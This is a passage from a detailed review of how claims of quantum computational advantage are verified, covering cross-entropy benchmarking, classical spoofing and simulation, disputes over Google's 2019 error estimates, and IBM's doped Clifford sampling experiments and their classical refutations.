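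A different score may help for some circuits. Bentsen, Fefferman and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient benchmarking of shallow all-to-all random quantum circuits*, studied very shallow circuits in which any two qubits can share a gate. They propose a nonlinear cross-entropy, which averages the logarithm of the ideal probability instead of the probability itself. In their model, this score ranks a perfect device above a noisy one, and a noisy one above the spoofer of Gao and colleagues, because it contains a term that is 1 for the perfect device, shrinks with noise and vanishes for the spoofer. Simulations of up to 40 qubits agreed with the model. The output of such shallow circuits is too unevenly spread for the noisy-circuit algorithm of Aharonov and colleagues to work, but this unevenness also breaks the existing proofs that ideal sampling is hard.

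Bentsen and colleagues do not rule out other spoofers and leave a more rigorous analysis for later. There is reason for caution, because the boson sampling teams also used a logarithmic score, and a program that kept likely outcomes beat it.

### A task defined after the attacks

Once spoofers existed, physicists had to say more precisely what the experiments had accomplished. Hangleiter distinguishes two versions of the task. In the first, a machine must return strings whose XEB, averaged over random circuits, is at least δ. Any method is allowed, including spoofing. In the second, finite-fidelity sampling, the machine receives a circuit and a specified way to measure each qubit. It must then sample from a state whose average fidelity with the ideal state is at least δ, and this state may depend only on the circuit, not on the measurements.

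The last condition requires the machine to fix one state before it is given the measurement. Without it, a program could return uniformly random strings, which could then be attributed to the equal-amplitude state, with its fidelity of 0.79. Hangleiter added the condition to the original definition after language models giving feedback on the draft pointed out this flaw.

The new definition correctly separates simulation from spoofing. The tensor-network programs that reproduced the 2019 samples pass because most of the network represents a single state, and the choice of measurement affects only a few tables at its edge. Gao and colleagues' spoofers fail because their states have an exponentially small fidelity. No known classical program performs the task efficiently at the fidelities the experiments reached. But Hangleiter concedes that the best theoretical evidence of hardness is for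 nearly perfect sampling, and calls this probably the strongest argument against the claim. At a fidelity of 0.001, the main evidence for hardness is that everyone who has tried to do better than the proportional saving has failed.

Critics can object that Google never claimed to have done this. The 2019 paper described the task as sampling the output of a random circuit, and the goal as an XEB high enough that matching it classically would be impractical. Hangleiter accepts the point but thinks an assessment should use what people have learned since. The experimenters, particularly at Quantinuum, also measured their noise in detail to argue for a certain fidelity, so the new task is related to what they did. In one very recent experiment, the team chose the measurement only after the machine had prepared the state, which literally satisfies the definition.

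That is a fair answer to the charge of moving the goalposts, but the new task gives outsiders weaker evidence than the old one was supposed to give. Anyone with the strings and enough computing power could have checked an XEB score. To accept the redefined claim, they must also trust the experimenters' account of their device, including the noise model and the assumption that another measurement would have worked equally well.

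## Inferring the score where it cannot be computed

Computing the XEB requires a classical simulation, because the score is an average of ideal probabilities. On a single large cloud server, Google's team needed 111 seconds to simulate a 32-qubit circuit with 14 cycles and 8,213 seconds for one with 38 qubits. The team used a supercomputer for some circuits of up to 43 qubits. It could not simulate the 53-qubit circuits with 20 cycles, and the hardness claim required that no one else could either.

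Computing the XEB requires accurate ideal probabilities however noisy the strings are, so a low score is no easier to compute than a high one. But a program that just has to match a fidelity of 0.002 needs to do only about 1/500 of a full simulation. Hangleiter points out that noisy experiments are therefore often easier to simulate than to verify. The teams had to estimate the scores of their hardest circuits from other circuits or other measurements.

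### Ways to estimate the score

The simplest method is to run smaller circuits, compute their scores and extend the trend to circuits too large to simulate. This assumes that no new kind of error appears in the larger circuits. Most of Google's test circuits also applied their two-qubit gates in an order that makes simulation easier. Google justifies this in its supplement by arguing that fidelity depends mainly on the number and quality of the gates, while the difficulty of simulation depends heavily on how they are arranged.

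Another method is to remove gates. In Google's hardest circuits, 35 of the 430 two-qubit gates cross a line that divides the chip in two. A patch circuit leaves out all 35, so a classical computer can score each half separately, and the team multiplies the two scores. An elided circuit leaves out only some of them (22, from the early cycles), so the halves still become entangled. The published score of 0.00224 comes from elided circuits. *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* reports that USTC's team used both kinds for its 56-qubit experiment.

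Inferring the full circuit's score from either variant assumes that the missing gates would have caused about as many errors as the idle time that replaces them. Where Google's team could also score the full circuits, patch circuits' scores were typically within 5% of the full circuits' scores, and at worst within 10%. Elided circuits' scores averaged 1.01 times those of the full circuits, with a standard deviation of 5%. But a patch circuit makes the same cut as Gao and colleagues' spoofer, so it can't reveal an error that occurs only when the two halves are entangled. Elided circuits are a better test for such errors, and the team estimated that its 53-qubit elided circuits had nearly as much entanglement between the halves as the full circuits.

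Quantinuum's team also ran circuits forward and then backward, undoing every gate in reverse order. A perfect machine would return every qubit to its starting value of 0, so the share of runs that end in all zeros shows how much noise there was. The method works at any size because it doesn't require computing an ideal probability. If both directions are equally noisy and their errors are independent, this share is roughly the square of the one-way fidelity, or about 1 run in 100 for a fidelity of 0.1.

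The weak point is that errors in the reversed gates might cancel errors in the original gates. Suppose every gate turns its qubit slightly too far, and every reversed gate turns it back too far by the same amount. The machine would then return all zeros every time, even though the state halfway through was wrong. Experimenters need separate evidence that such errors are small.

### The 2019 score from individual error rates

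The remaining method uses no large circuit at all. If errors are independent, the chance that a run has none is the product of the chances that each gate and each measurement works. Google's supplement gives this product as Formula 77. With the average error rates measured while all the gates were running in parallel, it works out as follows for the hardest circuits:

| Component | Number | Average error | Chance that all of them work |
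| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-qubit gates | 1,113 | 0.16% | 0.168 |
| Two-qubit gates | 430 | 0.62% | 0.069 |
| Measurements | 53 | 3.8% | 0.128 |
| Whole circuit | | | 0.0015 |

The reported score was 0.00224, so this estimate is about a third too low. A shortcut that Google's team later suggested gives 0.0023, but only because it leaves out some of the gates. It assigns each two-qubit gate an error of 0.93%, which includes the errors of two accompanying one-qubit gates. This covers 860 one-qubit gates and omits the other 253. Including them brings the result back down to 0.0015.

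This doesn't refute the reported score, because the product is very sensitive to its inputs. If every error rate were 6% lower, the product would be 0.0022. Formula 77 is meant to use the individual error rate of each gate and qubit. Using those rates, Google's team reported agreement to within 10–20% for patch circuits with around a thousand gates. Agreement that close requires the error rates to be right to within about 3% on average.

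### Disputes over Google's data

The mathematician Gil Kalai found this agreement suspiciously good and has spent years examining the 2019 data with several colleagues. He had predicted that noisy machines could not achieve quantum supremacy, and *Questions and Concerns About Google's Quantum Supremacy Claim* (Kalai, Rinott and Shoham, 2023) acknowledges that this prediction may have biased his assessment. The paper also reports that the data do not fit Google's noise model.

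Google's team had defended the agreement in November 2019 with three assumptions. It had estimated each error rate to within 20%, its mistakes in doing so were as likely to be too high as too low, and the errors themselves were independent. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of components. For 53 qubits and 14 cycles, the expected deviation of the prediction is

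0.2 × (√53 × 0.038 + √795 × 0.0016 + √301 × 0.0062) = 8.6%

If all the rates were instead 20% too high, the prediction would be wrong by a factor of nearly 3. The defence therefore depends heavily on the second assumption.

In *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments*, Kalai, Shoham and Carsten Voelkmann tried to reproduce Google's published predictions. Google had released only an average error for the two-qubit gates, so they read the individual values off a figure in the 2019 paper. Their results differed substantially from Google's. They also found that two sets of measurement errors from Google differed by much more than 20%. For one qubit, the rate of reading a 0 as a 1 was 12.96% in one file and 0.44% in the other. Replacing the average measurement error with the individual rates made the predictions worse.

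For the 53-qubit patch circuits with the harder gate order, the product of the two halves' scores was within about 10% of the prediction, but some individual halves were off by as much as 40–50%. Kalai and colleagues suspect that calibration optimised the results towards the expected values. They consider even the claims about 10 to 20 qubits inconclusive.

Google's team attributed one of the smaller discrepancies in the patch circuits to calibration for full circuits, and told the critics that its predictions allowed for small drifts in the error rates. Drift could explain some of the failure to reproduce the predictions. But until outsiders can repeat the calculation, they have little reason to count Formula 77 as independent support for the score.

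Aaronson gave a broader reply in the comments on *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a July 2026 blog post (NISQ stands for noisy intermediate-scale quantum). Several laboratories have found that a circuit's fidelity falls as the product of its gate fidelities, as the simplest noise models predict, and Aaronson thinks it ludicrous to suppose they are all wrong. Kalai answered that he had studied only some of the experiments, and that fidelity measures the chance that no error occurs, not how errors are correlated when they do occur.

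Kalai's point is correct but limited. Two gates that each fail 1% of the time both work 98.01% of the time if their failures are independent, and 99% of the time if they always fail together. Strong clustering across many gates should push the fidelity well above the product. The evidence from other laboratories is also less consistent than Aaronson suggests. In USTC's 83-qubit experiment, Formula 77 overestimated the XEB by factors of 1.2 to 3.7. The team's own model, which added errors from idle qubits and imperfect starting states, gave 0.8 to 1 times the measured score for 31 qubits, but only 0.5 to 0.7 times for 83. A twofold error wouldn't overturn the claim of advantage, but it is far from agreement within 10%.

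### Agreement and later confirmation

Hangleiter defends the estimates mainly on the grounds that different methods gave consistent answers. Extrapolating from small circuits to large ones gave the same score as extrapolating from easy gate arrangements to hard ones. The methods could all be wrong only if something changed exactly where the circuits become too hard to simulate. Slides from the 2020 Hot Chips conference use the same agreement to conclude that errors do not depend on entanglement or computational complexity.

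This is good evidence, but the methods are less independent than they may seem. Google ran its small, patch and elided circuits on one chip and scored them with the same fitted descriptions of its gates, so a fault in either could affect every estimate. Quantinuum's forward-and-backward runs add more independent evidence because they use different hardware and don't require a classical calculation of ideal probabilities.

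Better evidence came when classical simulation methods improved enough to handle the 2019 circuits. According to Hangleiter, researchers have since used them to compute the experiment's XEB, which lay within the error bars of the original estimate. Google's team had published that estimate years before anyone could check it, so the comparison tested the extrapolation. It doesn't settle how the team calibrated the chip, because the ideal probabilities still depend on the fitted gate descriptions. It is also a single success, for the smallest of the experiments, and nobody has been able to repeat it for the 70-qubit or 83-qubit ones.

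### Hagar's dilemma

The confirmation came only after the hardness claim had failed. Amit Hagar, a philosopher of physics, argues in *The Quantum Advantage Bind* (July 2026) that this is unavoidable. He starts from the premise that, outside special cases, people can check a quantum computation only by repeating it classically and comparing the results. If a classical computer can do that, there is no quantum advantage, and if it can't, nobody has checked the answer. He compares this to a race in which the referee is the other runner and can time you only by keeping up.

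On this view, extrapolation doesn't solve the problem. Experimenters measure error rates where classical computers can check the results, then assume that the same rates hold where they can't. Hagar describes one recent experiment in which the team verified the output up to a certain size and claimed an advantage at a much larger one. The team estimated the larger run's accuracy from the machine's own error model and a correction factor fitted to its small runs.

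Hagar accepts that the dilemma does not always hold. Cryptographic protocols could in principle let a classical computer check a quantum one, and anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them. His claim is about the demonstrations so far, none of which has used such a protocol.

Even for those demonstrations, the two options are less exclusive than the slogan implies, because checking and matching are both a matter of how much computation they take. If a device produces its strings in minutes and a supercomputer needs months to score them, the result is checkable and the device still has a large lead. The 2019 result was also unchecked at first, but the same strings were checked later and the estimate proved correct. Hagar is right, however, that a bigger lead means a check takes more computation, and that the most impressive experiments currently have no direct check.

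### A game between a sceptic and an experimenter

Stilck França and Garcia-Patron (2020) proved a precise version of part of this argument in *A game of quantum advantage*. In their game, Bob has a quantum device and Alice, a sceptic, has only classical computers. Both send strings to a referee.

1. Alice proposes a program that she says imitates the device. The first one can simply return random strings.
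2. Bob replies with a test function, which gives every string a number between −1 and 1. Its average over the device's strings must differ from its average over Alice's by at least ε.
3. Alice changes her program so that it matches the device on all the tests so far, and the next round begins.

Bob can often distinguish Alice's strings from the device's with a simple test. For example, the first program by Pan and Zhang kept some bits fixed at 0 while it searched for likely strings. If Alice uses that program, Bob can check one of those bits, which is 0 in all of her strings but in only about half of the device's.

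Alice also has a systematic strategy. She chooses the sign of each test function so that her average is the higher one, then gives each string x the weight

exp(−(ε/4) × the sum of all the test functions so far at x)

This makes the strings she returned too often less likely. Each round reduces the relative entropy, a measure of how far her distribution is from the device's, by at least ε²/8. Random circuits spread their output so evenly that she starts close. Under the Porter-Thomas law, the relative entropy between the ideal distribution and uniformly random strings is about 0.42, however many qubits there are. If ε is 0.1, Bob runs out of valid tests after at most about 340 rounds.

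Alice samples from her final distribution by drawing random strings and accepting each with probability proportional to its weight. Because there are few rounds, the weights can't differ too much, so she doesn't reject too many strings.

By the theorem, if Bob can always find a test function that a classical computer can evaluate in polynomial time, Alice needs only about 1/ε² rounds to get within ε of the device's distribution. She can then sample in time that grows as e^(c/ε) for some constant c, which is efficient as long as ε shrinks no faster than 1/log n for n qubits. So if random circuits are hard to sample from at that accuracy, Bob can't have an efficient test against every rival.

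A second theorem suggests that Bob would struggle even in the first round. Suppose an efficient yes-or-no test accepts 60% of strings from an ideal device and 50% of random strings. Alice can draw random strings and keep only those that pass. Their average ideal probability is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times the overall average, so they have an XEB of 0.2. Alice can therefore use an efficient test that distinguishes the device's strings from random strings to spoof XEB.

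These results are narrower than Hagar's dilemma. They cover efficient tests that average a function over single strings, with an extension to blocks of strings, but not every efficient test that examines many strings together. The main theorem concerns noiseless random circuits, so it doesn't rule out checks on more structured circuits. It also doesn't apply to the XEB, which takes exponential time to compute. Stilck França and Garcia-Patron describe a "sweet spot" in which circuits are small enough to score and noise is low enough for the available samples to reveal a signal. Experiments can be checked there, but the method doesn't scale to larger machines.

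### The exchange between Aaronson and Hagar

In July 2026, Aaronson posted a reply to Hagar's paper *The NISQ Trap*, which argued that classical methods had undermined nearly every claimed advantage of noisy quantum machines. Hagar answered in the comments. They first disputed whether classical computers can simulate the current sampling experiments. Aaronson thinks the experiments clearly moved beyond classical simulation about two years earlier, barring a breakthrough in classical algorithms. Hagar had relied on an October 2025 algorithm for noisy circuits, and Aaronson objected that its running time grows exponentially with circuit depth. Hagar replied that the main theorem in the algorithm's paper removes this dependence, provided that certain correlations decay exponentially.

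Aaronson accepted the correction but thought the algorithm worked because very deep noisy circuits produce almost pure noise. He argued that Google's and Quantinuum's experiments can't be in that regime because they still have measurable XEB scores. Hagar replied that the algorithm doesn't require pure noise and can be compatible with a nonzero XEB score. He also called the argument circular because the experiments' scores are themselves extrapolated. That is a fair objection to using the score as proof. But Hagar agrees that nobody has reproduced the samples, and it is an open question whether the algorithm would be practical for these circuits, so the case for a present advantage is still stronger.

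Aaronson and Hagar largely agree on verification. Aaronson wrote that the central drawback of the experiments is now that checking the samples directly seems as intractable for a classical computer as spoofing them, rather than doubt about the advantage. Hagar welcomed this as his own main claim. Both also consider a recent Google experiment outside random circuit sampling a candidate for an advantage that others can verify.

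Aaronson and Hagar disagree about how far theory can replace a direct test. Aaronson rejects what he calls naive empiricism, citing health officials who said in January 2020 that there was no evidence of person-to-person transmission of COVID, when existing knowledge already made it very likely. In the same way, he says, it would be shocking if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible. Hagar replies that quantum mechanics doesn't guarantee well-behaved noise. The proofs that error correction will work assume that correlations between errors decay quickly, and he cites a 2026 study in which noise correlated over time substantially affected superconducting qubits. He proposes running even a single qubit for a long time and measuring how quickly the correlations in its noise fade.

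Aaronson answered that the failure of one theorem's assumptions would not be enough to make quantum speedups impossible. Every realistic quantum system would also need an efficient classical simulation, and he thinks sceptics should explain how that could be. Hagar said he was questioning only whether error correction will work at scale. Neither rules out scalable error correction, and both regard a machine that has it as the real goal. Aaronson considers the remaining disagreement, about how impressive the current experiments are, less important.

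### Trusted and untrusted devices

Hangleiter compares the present evidence to early Bell tests. In a Bell test, physicists measure pairs of entangled particles and calculate how strongly the results are correlated. If ordinary local causes fixed the results in advance, the correlation could not exceed a certain limit. Alain Aspect and others exceeded it in the 1980s, but their experiments had loopholes that left room for a contrived local explanation. Few physicists doubted the result, and later experiments closed the loopholes. The comparison works well for the assumptions about noise but less well for the missing score, because Bell experimenters could calculate their correlation directly from their data.

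The extrapolations provide almost no evidence unless one can assume that the results aren't faked. Physicists studying nature can reasonably assume this, but a customer who buys time on a remote quantum computer can't. Classical computers can simulate small, patch and elided circuits, and a vendor can recognise these circuits from their gates. A dishonest vendor could simulate them, add the expected amount of noise, and return worthless strings for the hard circuits. The forward-and-backward test is even easier to fake, because the vendor only has to return all zeros in the right share of runs.

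This matters for certified randomness, a proposed use of random circuit sampling in which a customer receives random bits along with evidence that they were not computed in advance. *Further Statistical Study of NISQ Experiments* objects that the customer needs this evidence only because the source may be dishonest, and that a certificate relying on extrapolation fails in that case. Hangleiter is convinced of the advantage by the standards of physics, but also calls verification the biggest weakness of these experiments. Fixing this weakness requires tests that do not rely on the vendor's account of the device.

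Little of this debate has reached the wider field. Hangleiter expected an overwhelming yes in his informal poll, but fewer than half seemed to believe in the advantage. He later learned in conversation that many had dismissed the claim when classical programs simulated the 2019 experiment and had not followed the larger experiments since. They mainly doubted that this one early experiment was hard to simulate classically, not that its score was right.

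## Checks built into the quantum circuit

Random circuits are hard to check partly because they have no structure a verifier could use. Several groups have therefore designed tasks with a planted check, a feature added so that the result can be checked. In 2022 Aaronson listed three requirements for a good experiment: near-term hardware can run it, a classical computer can check it efficiently, and theorists have reason to expect a lasting advantage. Nobody then knew how to meet more than two at once. Random circuit sampling lacks the efficient check, and Quantum Frontiers' *What is next in quantum advantage?* notes that the tests that have one need about as many qubits and operations as factoring. Planted checks are an attempt to meet all three requirements, but a classical algorithm may be able to use the planted feature too.

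### Secrets hidden in IQP circuits

In 2009 Dan Shepherd and Michael Bremner proposed a test based on instantaneous quantum polynomial-time (IQP) circuits, whose gates can run in any order without changing the result. The verifier picks a secret string s of zeros and ones, builds a circuit around it, and publishes the circuit but not s. For each string x the device returns, the verifier counts the positions where x and s both have a 1. The count is even for about 85% of strings from an ideal quantum computer and for 50% of random strings. The best classical method Shepherd and Bremner knew of reached 75%, so a few hundred strings are enough to distinguish it from an ideal quantum computer.

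The 75% method works on the published list of gates, treating each gate as a row of zeros and ones with a 1 for every qubit it acts on. The rows that have an odd overlap with s form an error-correcting code, which produces the 85% figure, and the other rows are decoys. The method picks two random strings, d and e, and adds up all the rows that have an odd overlap with both, counting 1 + 1 as 0. Because of the code's properties, the sum has an odd overlap with s only if d and e both select codewords with an odd number of 1s. Each does so half the time, so the overlap with s is even 75% of the time.

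*Forging quantum data* (Kahanamoku-Meyer, 2023) turned this into an attack by keeping d fixed and varying only e. Half of all choices of d select an even codeword. Every sum then has an even overlap with s, so each sum gives a linear equation for the bits of s. With enough equations, only a few candidates for s remain, and the program tests each one by checking whether the rows that candidate picks out form the right code. If none does, the program tries another d. The attack was fast for hundreds of qubits, and it recovered the secret of a $25 challenge that Shepherd and Bremner had posted online. Anyone who knows s can easily write down strings that pass the test.

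The attack never simulates the circuit, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that IQP circuits are hard to simulate. But the test also required that nobody could find the secret in the published circuit, and there was much less evidence for that. Bremner, Bin Cheng and Zhengfeng Ji later proposed a version with a broader family of codes, and David Gross and Hangleiter found ways to extract secrets from that version too.

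### Peaked circuits

A peaked circuit returns one string far more often than any other. Aaronson and Zhang (2024), in *On Verifiable Quantum Advantage With Peaked Circuit Sampling*, proposed such circuits because the likely string can serve as the check. Whoever builds the circuit knows the string in advance and only has to see whether the quantum computer finds it.

The company BlueQubit built large circuits of this type. Its *Quantum Advantage You Can Actually Verify* describes starting with a shallow random circuit and adding a layer of gates that concentrates the probability on a chosen string. Shallow circuits are easy to simulate, so the company made them bigger and disguised their structure, for example by inserting blocks of gates that do nothing overall. It called the results "our unbreakable circuits". Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues (2025) were more cautious in the accompanying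 paper, *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits*. They claimed only a heuristic advantage because they had no theory connecting their construction to peaked circuits in general.

The claim lasted about four months. In October 2025 the team reported that Quantinuum's H2 had found the peak of a circuit with 2,000 two-qubit gates in under two hours. According to IBM's blog post *Quantum Advantage Tracker*, BlueQubit's classical method would have needed an estimated 3.2 million years. In December, one of IBM's processors took under 12 minutes to find the peak of a circuit with 5,000 gates, a task estimated to take almost four months classically. By February 2026 new classical programs were solving BlueQubit's circuits in between a few seconds and an hour. For one circuit with about 4,000 gates, Quantum Advantage Tracker's *Advantage trackers* lists a quantum entry that took 633 seconds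 on the quantum processor plus 197 seconds of classical processing, and two purely classical entries that took 2,400 and 38 seconds, each on a single GPU.

The peak makes the rival's job easier because there is only one string to find. Suppose the peak has a probability of 10% and the rest of the output is spread evenly. Each bit then agrees with the peak in 10% + 45% = 55% of runs. A program that can estimate the bits one at a time, accurately enough to distinguish 55% from 45%, can find the string without sampling from the circuit. The disguise can also fail. The entry that took 38 seconds used a method called iterative cancellation, which, judging by its name, looks for the gates that undo one another, and the inserted blocks were meant to hide those gates.

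The check correctly confirmed that the quantum computers had found the right strings, but it could not show that finding them was hard for classical computers. The estimate of 3.2 million years was extrapolated from one classical method.

### A check on the run instead of the output

On 30 July 2026, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a quantum advantage with evidence that the machine had computed accurately. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reported that the scientists had dared others to prove them wrong. Their method, doped Clifford sampling, builds its check into the circuit's run, so the output can stay as spread out as that of a random circuit. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, describe a revised experiment with 64 qubits in a ring instead of the 70 in a line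 that they announced in July.

The method starts with a Clifford circuit, which uses a restricted set of gates that a classical computer can simulate efficiently. Clifford gates turn each Pauli operator, the joint measurement described earlier, into a single Pauli operator, whereas most gates turn it into a combination of several. A program can therefore track n Pauli operators instead of 2ⁿ amplitudes. All the qubits start at 0, so the result of measuring any group of them jointly is certain. At the end, the results of 2ⁿ joint measurements, called stabilizers, are still certain, and a classical computer can work out what these measurements are.

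The fidelity of the real state is exactly the average result of these measurements, if one counts an expected result as +1 and the opposite as −1. For two qubits in an equal combination of 00 and 11, the stabilizers are II, XX, ZZ and −YY, so

fidelity = (1 + ⟨XX⟩ + ⟨ZZ⟩ − ⟨YY⟩)/4

where the angle brackets are averages over many runs. If noise reduces each of the three correlations from 1 to 0.6 in size, the fidelity is (1 + 3 × 0.6)/4 = 0.7. For 64 qubits there are far too many stabilizers to measure, but a random selection gives an unbiased estimate of the average. Martiel and colleagues used 80. This method, direct fidelity estimation, needs no model of the noise and no ideal output probabilities.

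The next step adds check qubits, 12 of them in the ring experiment. Each one interacts with a neighbouring data qubit several times during the run. The team timed these interactions so that their effects cancel if there are no errors, leaving the check qubit with a known value. An error between interactions can prevent the cancellation and flip that value. The team discarded every run in which a check qubit had the wrong value, which left about one run in 2,600. The checks catch 93% of single errors, and they raised the fidelity by a factor of 131, from about 0.003 to 0.38.

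### Making the circuit hard without disturbing the checks

The circuit described so far is easy to simulate, so the team made it hard by adding T gates, which are small rotations outside the Clifford set. The computation needed by the usual methods for nearly Clifford circuits grows exponentially with the number of T gates. Martiel and colleagues cite a conjecture that simulating t T gates requires on the order of 2^(0.228t) terms, which is about 4 × 10²¹ for 314 T gates. Storing all the amplitudes of 64 qubits would take about 150,000 petabytes.

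T gates generally interfere with the checks. But a T gate is a weighted sum of doing nothing and applying the Pauli operator Z, so if a Z error at some point in the circuit would not flip any check qubit, a T gate there won't either. The team searched for such places, removed the redundant ones, and put a T gate in each of the 314 that remained. IBM's hardware carries out a T gate by changing the reference for later control signals, so the gate should add no noise.

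The fidelity of the new circuit can't be measured directly, but Martiel and colleagues derived a lower bound on it. They considered the errors that the checks miss. In a Clifford circuit, such an error either leaves the final state exactly right (a harmless error) or makes it perpendicular to the right state. There is nothing in between. The fidelity F₁ of the Clifford circuit is therefore the share of accepted runs with no error or only a harmless one. Adding T gates does not change which errors the checks miss, and a run without errors is still right. At worst, all the harmless errors become harmful, so the fidelity F₂ of the hard circuit satisfies

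F₂ ≥ F₁ − (probability that an accepted run had a harmless error)

Harmless errors are rare in random Clifford circuits. In the team's simulations, their share was no more than about 0.010. Subtracting the upper limit for this share from the lower limit for F₁ gives a fidelity of at least 0.349 at 95% confidence. The team then collected 1,389 accepted samples from the hard circuit in 14.5 minutes.

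### What the fidelity bound assumes

IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* calls the extrapolated scores of earlier experiments a "proxy of a proxy". The new bound is better because it comes from a measured fidelity and allows for noise that is strong, uneven and correlated in space and time. It assumes that errors behave like random Pauli operators, which the team arranged by randomising the gates from run to run. It also assumes that the noise was the same with and without T gates, so the team interleaved the two kinds of run over five hours. Someone who receives only the output strings can't verify any of this, and Martiel and colleagues say their certificate depends on the device.

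The paper's main evidence that the T gates were noiseless is weaker than it looks. The share of accepted runs was the same with and without them, and the paper argues that noise from the T gates would have lowered it. That argument assumes that X, Y and Z errors are equally likely, but the T gates are exactly where the checks miss Z errors. If every T gate had rotated its qubit by slightly the wrong angle, this would have added a Z error without changing the acceptance rate. This is shared structure, because the rule that lets T gates past the checks also lets through the most obvious way for them to go wrong.

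Other tests helped cover this gap. The team measured the fidelity directly for a circuit with only 5 T gates, and for circuits with Clifford rotations in place of T gates. It also calculated the XEB for a circuit with 75 T gates, which was still possible to simulate. All the results agreed with the bound. None tested the full circuit with 314 T gates, which would have required simulating it.

### Simulating the version on a line

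The July version had 70 qubits in a line, 70 layers of two-qubit gates and 468 T gates. It produced 2,051 samples in 16.1 minutes, with a fidelity of at least 0.284. By August, Manabe, Gu and Pan had computed the exact probability of every sample (*Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*, 2026).

They simulated the circuit by working along the line of qubits from one end, one qubit at a time, treating each qubit's whole history as a unit. A program that follows the circuit in time has to track all 70 qubits, but this method only has to store the connections between the qubits it has finished and the next one. Neighbouring qubits share a gate in every second layer, which makes 35 gates per pair, and each gate of this type adds one connection with two possible values. The largest table therefore has 2³⁵ entries and takes up 256 GiB, which fits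 on eight GPUs. The T gates don't change the computing resources needed, because each acts on a single qubit and the program absorbs it into that qubit's history.

IBM's team had run a general search for a good order in which to combine the tables, and the best order it found needed a table with 2⁴³ entries. The circuit's regular pattern allowed an order that needed a table 256 times smaller. On 256 GPUs, Manabe and colleagues processed all 2,051 strings in 37 minutes. They estimated that producing samples of the same fidelity would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum processor had needed.

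Their calculation also tested the claim that the machine had run the circuit accurately. They used the exact probabilities to compute a logarithmic version of the XEB, which was 0.350 (95% interval 0.298 to 0.403). This result is consistent with IBM's lower bound of 0.284 and did not rely on the checks or on the comparison with the Clifford circuit. The hardness claim had failed within weeks, but the same calculation supported the execution claim.

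The paper also discusses ways to make the circuit harder to simulate. Every two additional layers double the memory needed but also add errors. More complicated two-qubit gates would increase the largest table from 2³⁵ to 2⁶⁹ entries, but a general gate of this kind is not a Clifford gate, so the checks would stop working. Joining the ends of the line into a ring removes the end from which the program starts, and the checks still work. IBM's team chose the ring, and Manabe, Gu and Pan became co-authors of the revised paper.

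### Sampling both remaining circuits

The ring version went up in September 2026 on the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where researchers post quantum and classical results for the same problems. An entry opened 11 days later contained Kim Renaud's method for computing the exact probabilities of the quantum processor's samples. In *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to calculate an XEB of 0.390, with an uncertainty of 0.034. The bound was 0.349, and the Clifford circuit had a measured fidelity of 0.38. This calculation was the missing test of the full circuit, because the strings would not have matched the ideal probabilities this well if the T gates had been badly wrong in a way the checks could not detect.

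In November Qiu and colleagues went further, using eight GPUs to draw their own samples for both the ring version and an earlier experiment with 70 qubits and no T gates.

| | 70 qubits, quantum | 70 qubits, classical | 64-qubit ring, quantum | 64-qubit ring, classical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity | 0.37 | exact, apart from rounding | at least 0.349 | at least 0.908 |
| XEB | 0.466 | 1.025 | 0.390 | 1.009 |
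| Samples | 1,726 | 3,452 in two batches | 1,389 | 1,389 |
| Running time | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds for the first batch | 870 seconds | 864 seconds |

The earlier experiment ran a Clifford circuit and then measured the qubits in directions outside the Clifford set, which was supposed to make sampling hard. Its designers had estimated classical running times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. Those estimates were high because the two halves of the state are maximally entangled, but this also makes sampling easy. If two qubits are maximally entangled, measuring one in any direction gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the result determines the state of the other. Qiu and colleagues therefore chose 35 of the 70 bits by coin flip, calculated the resulting state of the other 35 qubits, which has only 2³⁵ amplitudes, and sampled from it. The method would become impractical between 80 and 90 qubits.

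The ring version needed another approach because of its T gates. Qiu and colleagues replaced each T gate with an extra qubit, producing a 378-qubit Clifford circuit, and then summed over the possible values of the extra qubits. For each sample, the program chose 44 bits at random, computed the probabilities of the roughly one million ways to fill in the other 20, and drew those 20 bits according to these probabilities. This would be exact if all combinations of the first 44 bits were equally likely, and for a well-scrambled circuit they nearly are.

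To measure the remaining error, the team picked 64 of the 1,389 samples before the run and recomputed them with higher precision, which gave the fidelity bound of 0.908. With only 64 audits, even a perfect sampler could not have achieved a bound above 0.911. Because both programs are simulators rather than spoofers, they refute the hardness claim for these circuits at their present size but not the execution claim.

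### Why checking left the circuit easier to simulate

Qiu and colleagues attribute the weakness of the ring version to the rule for placing T gates. Tracing a check backwards through the circuit from its final measurement shows what it detects. At each point, the check acts on a given qubit as I, X, Y or Z. A Z error on that qubit at that point goes undetected only if every check acts on the qubit there as I or Z.

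Near the end of the circuit, most checks act on most qubits as I, so T gates can go in many places. Further back, each check has spread over many qubits and acts on them as X, Y or Z more or less at random. If only one check acts on a qubit, it acts as Z a third of the time, which allows a T gate. If two checks act on the qubit with different letters, at least one of them isn't Z, so a T gate isn't possible.

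Qiu and colleagues could count the possible places for the 70-qubit version with T gates, because its check circuit is public. In the first 59 layers, the rule allowed at most 7% of places in any layer. This rose to 32% in the next ten layers and 89% in the last layer. In the ring version, 278 of the 314 T gates are in the last ten layers, and only one is in the first 50 of the 73 layers.

Late T gates add little to the cost because they have few layers left in which to affect other qubits. The memory Qiu and colleagues' method needs depends on a number they call the width, w, since the largest table has 2ʷ entries. They divide the circuit at some point in time and prove that

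w ≤ (independent T gates before the cut) + (entanglement before the cut) + 1 + (two-qubit gates after the cut that connect the two sides of a spatial division)

If this sum exceeds the number of qubits, the number of qubits is the bound instead. T gates after the cut don't appear in the formula and increase the running time only in proportion to their number. With a cut after layer 52 of the ring version, the sum is 2 + 31 + 1 + 22 = 56. This bound is loose, and the best known method has a width of 36.

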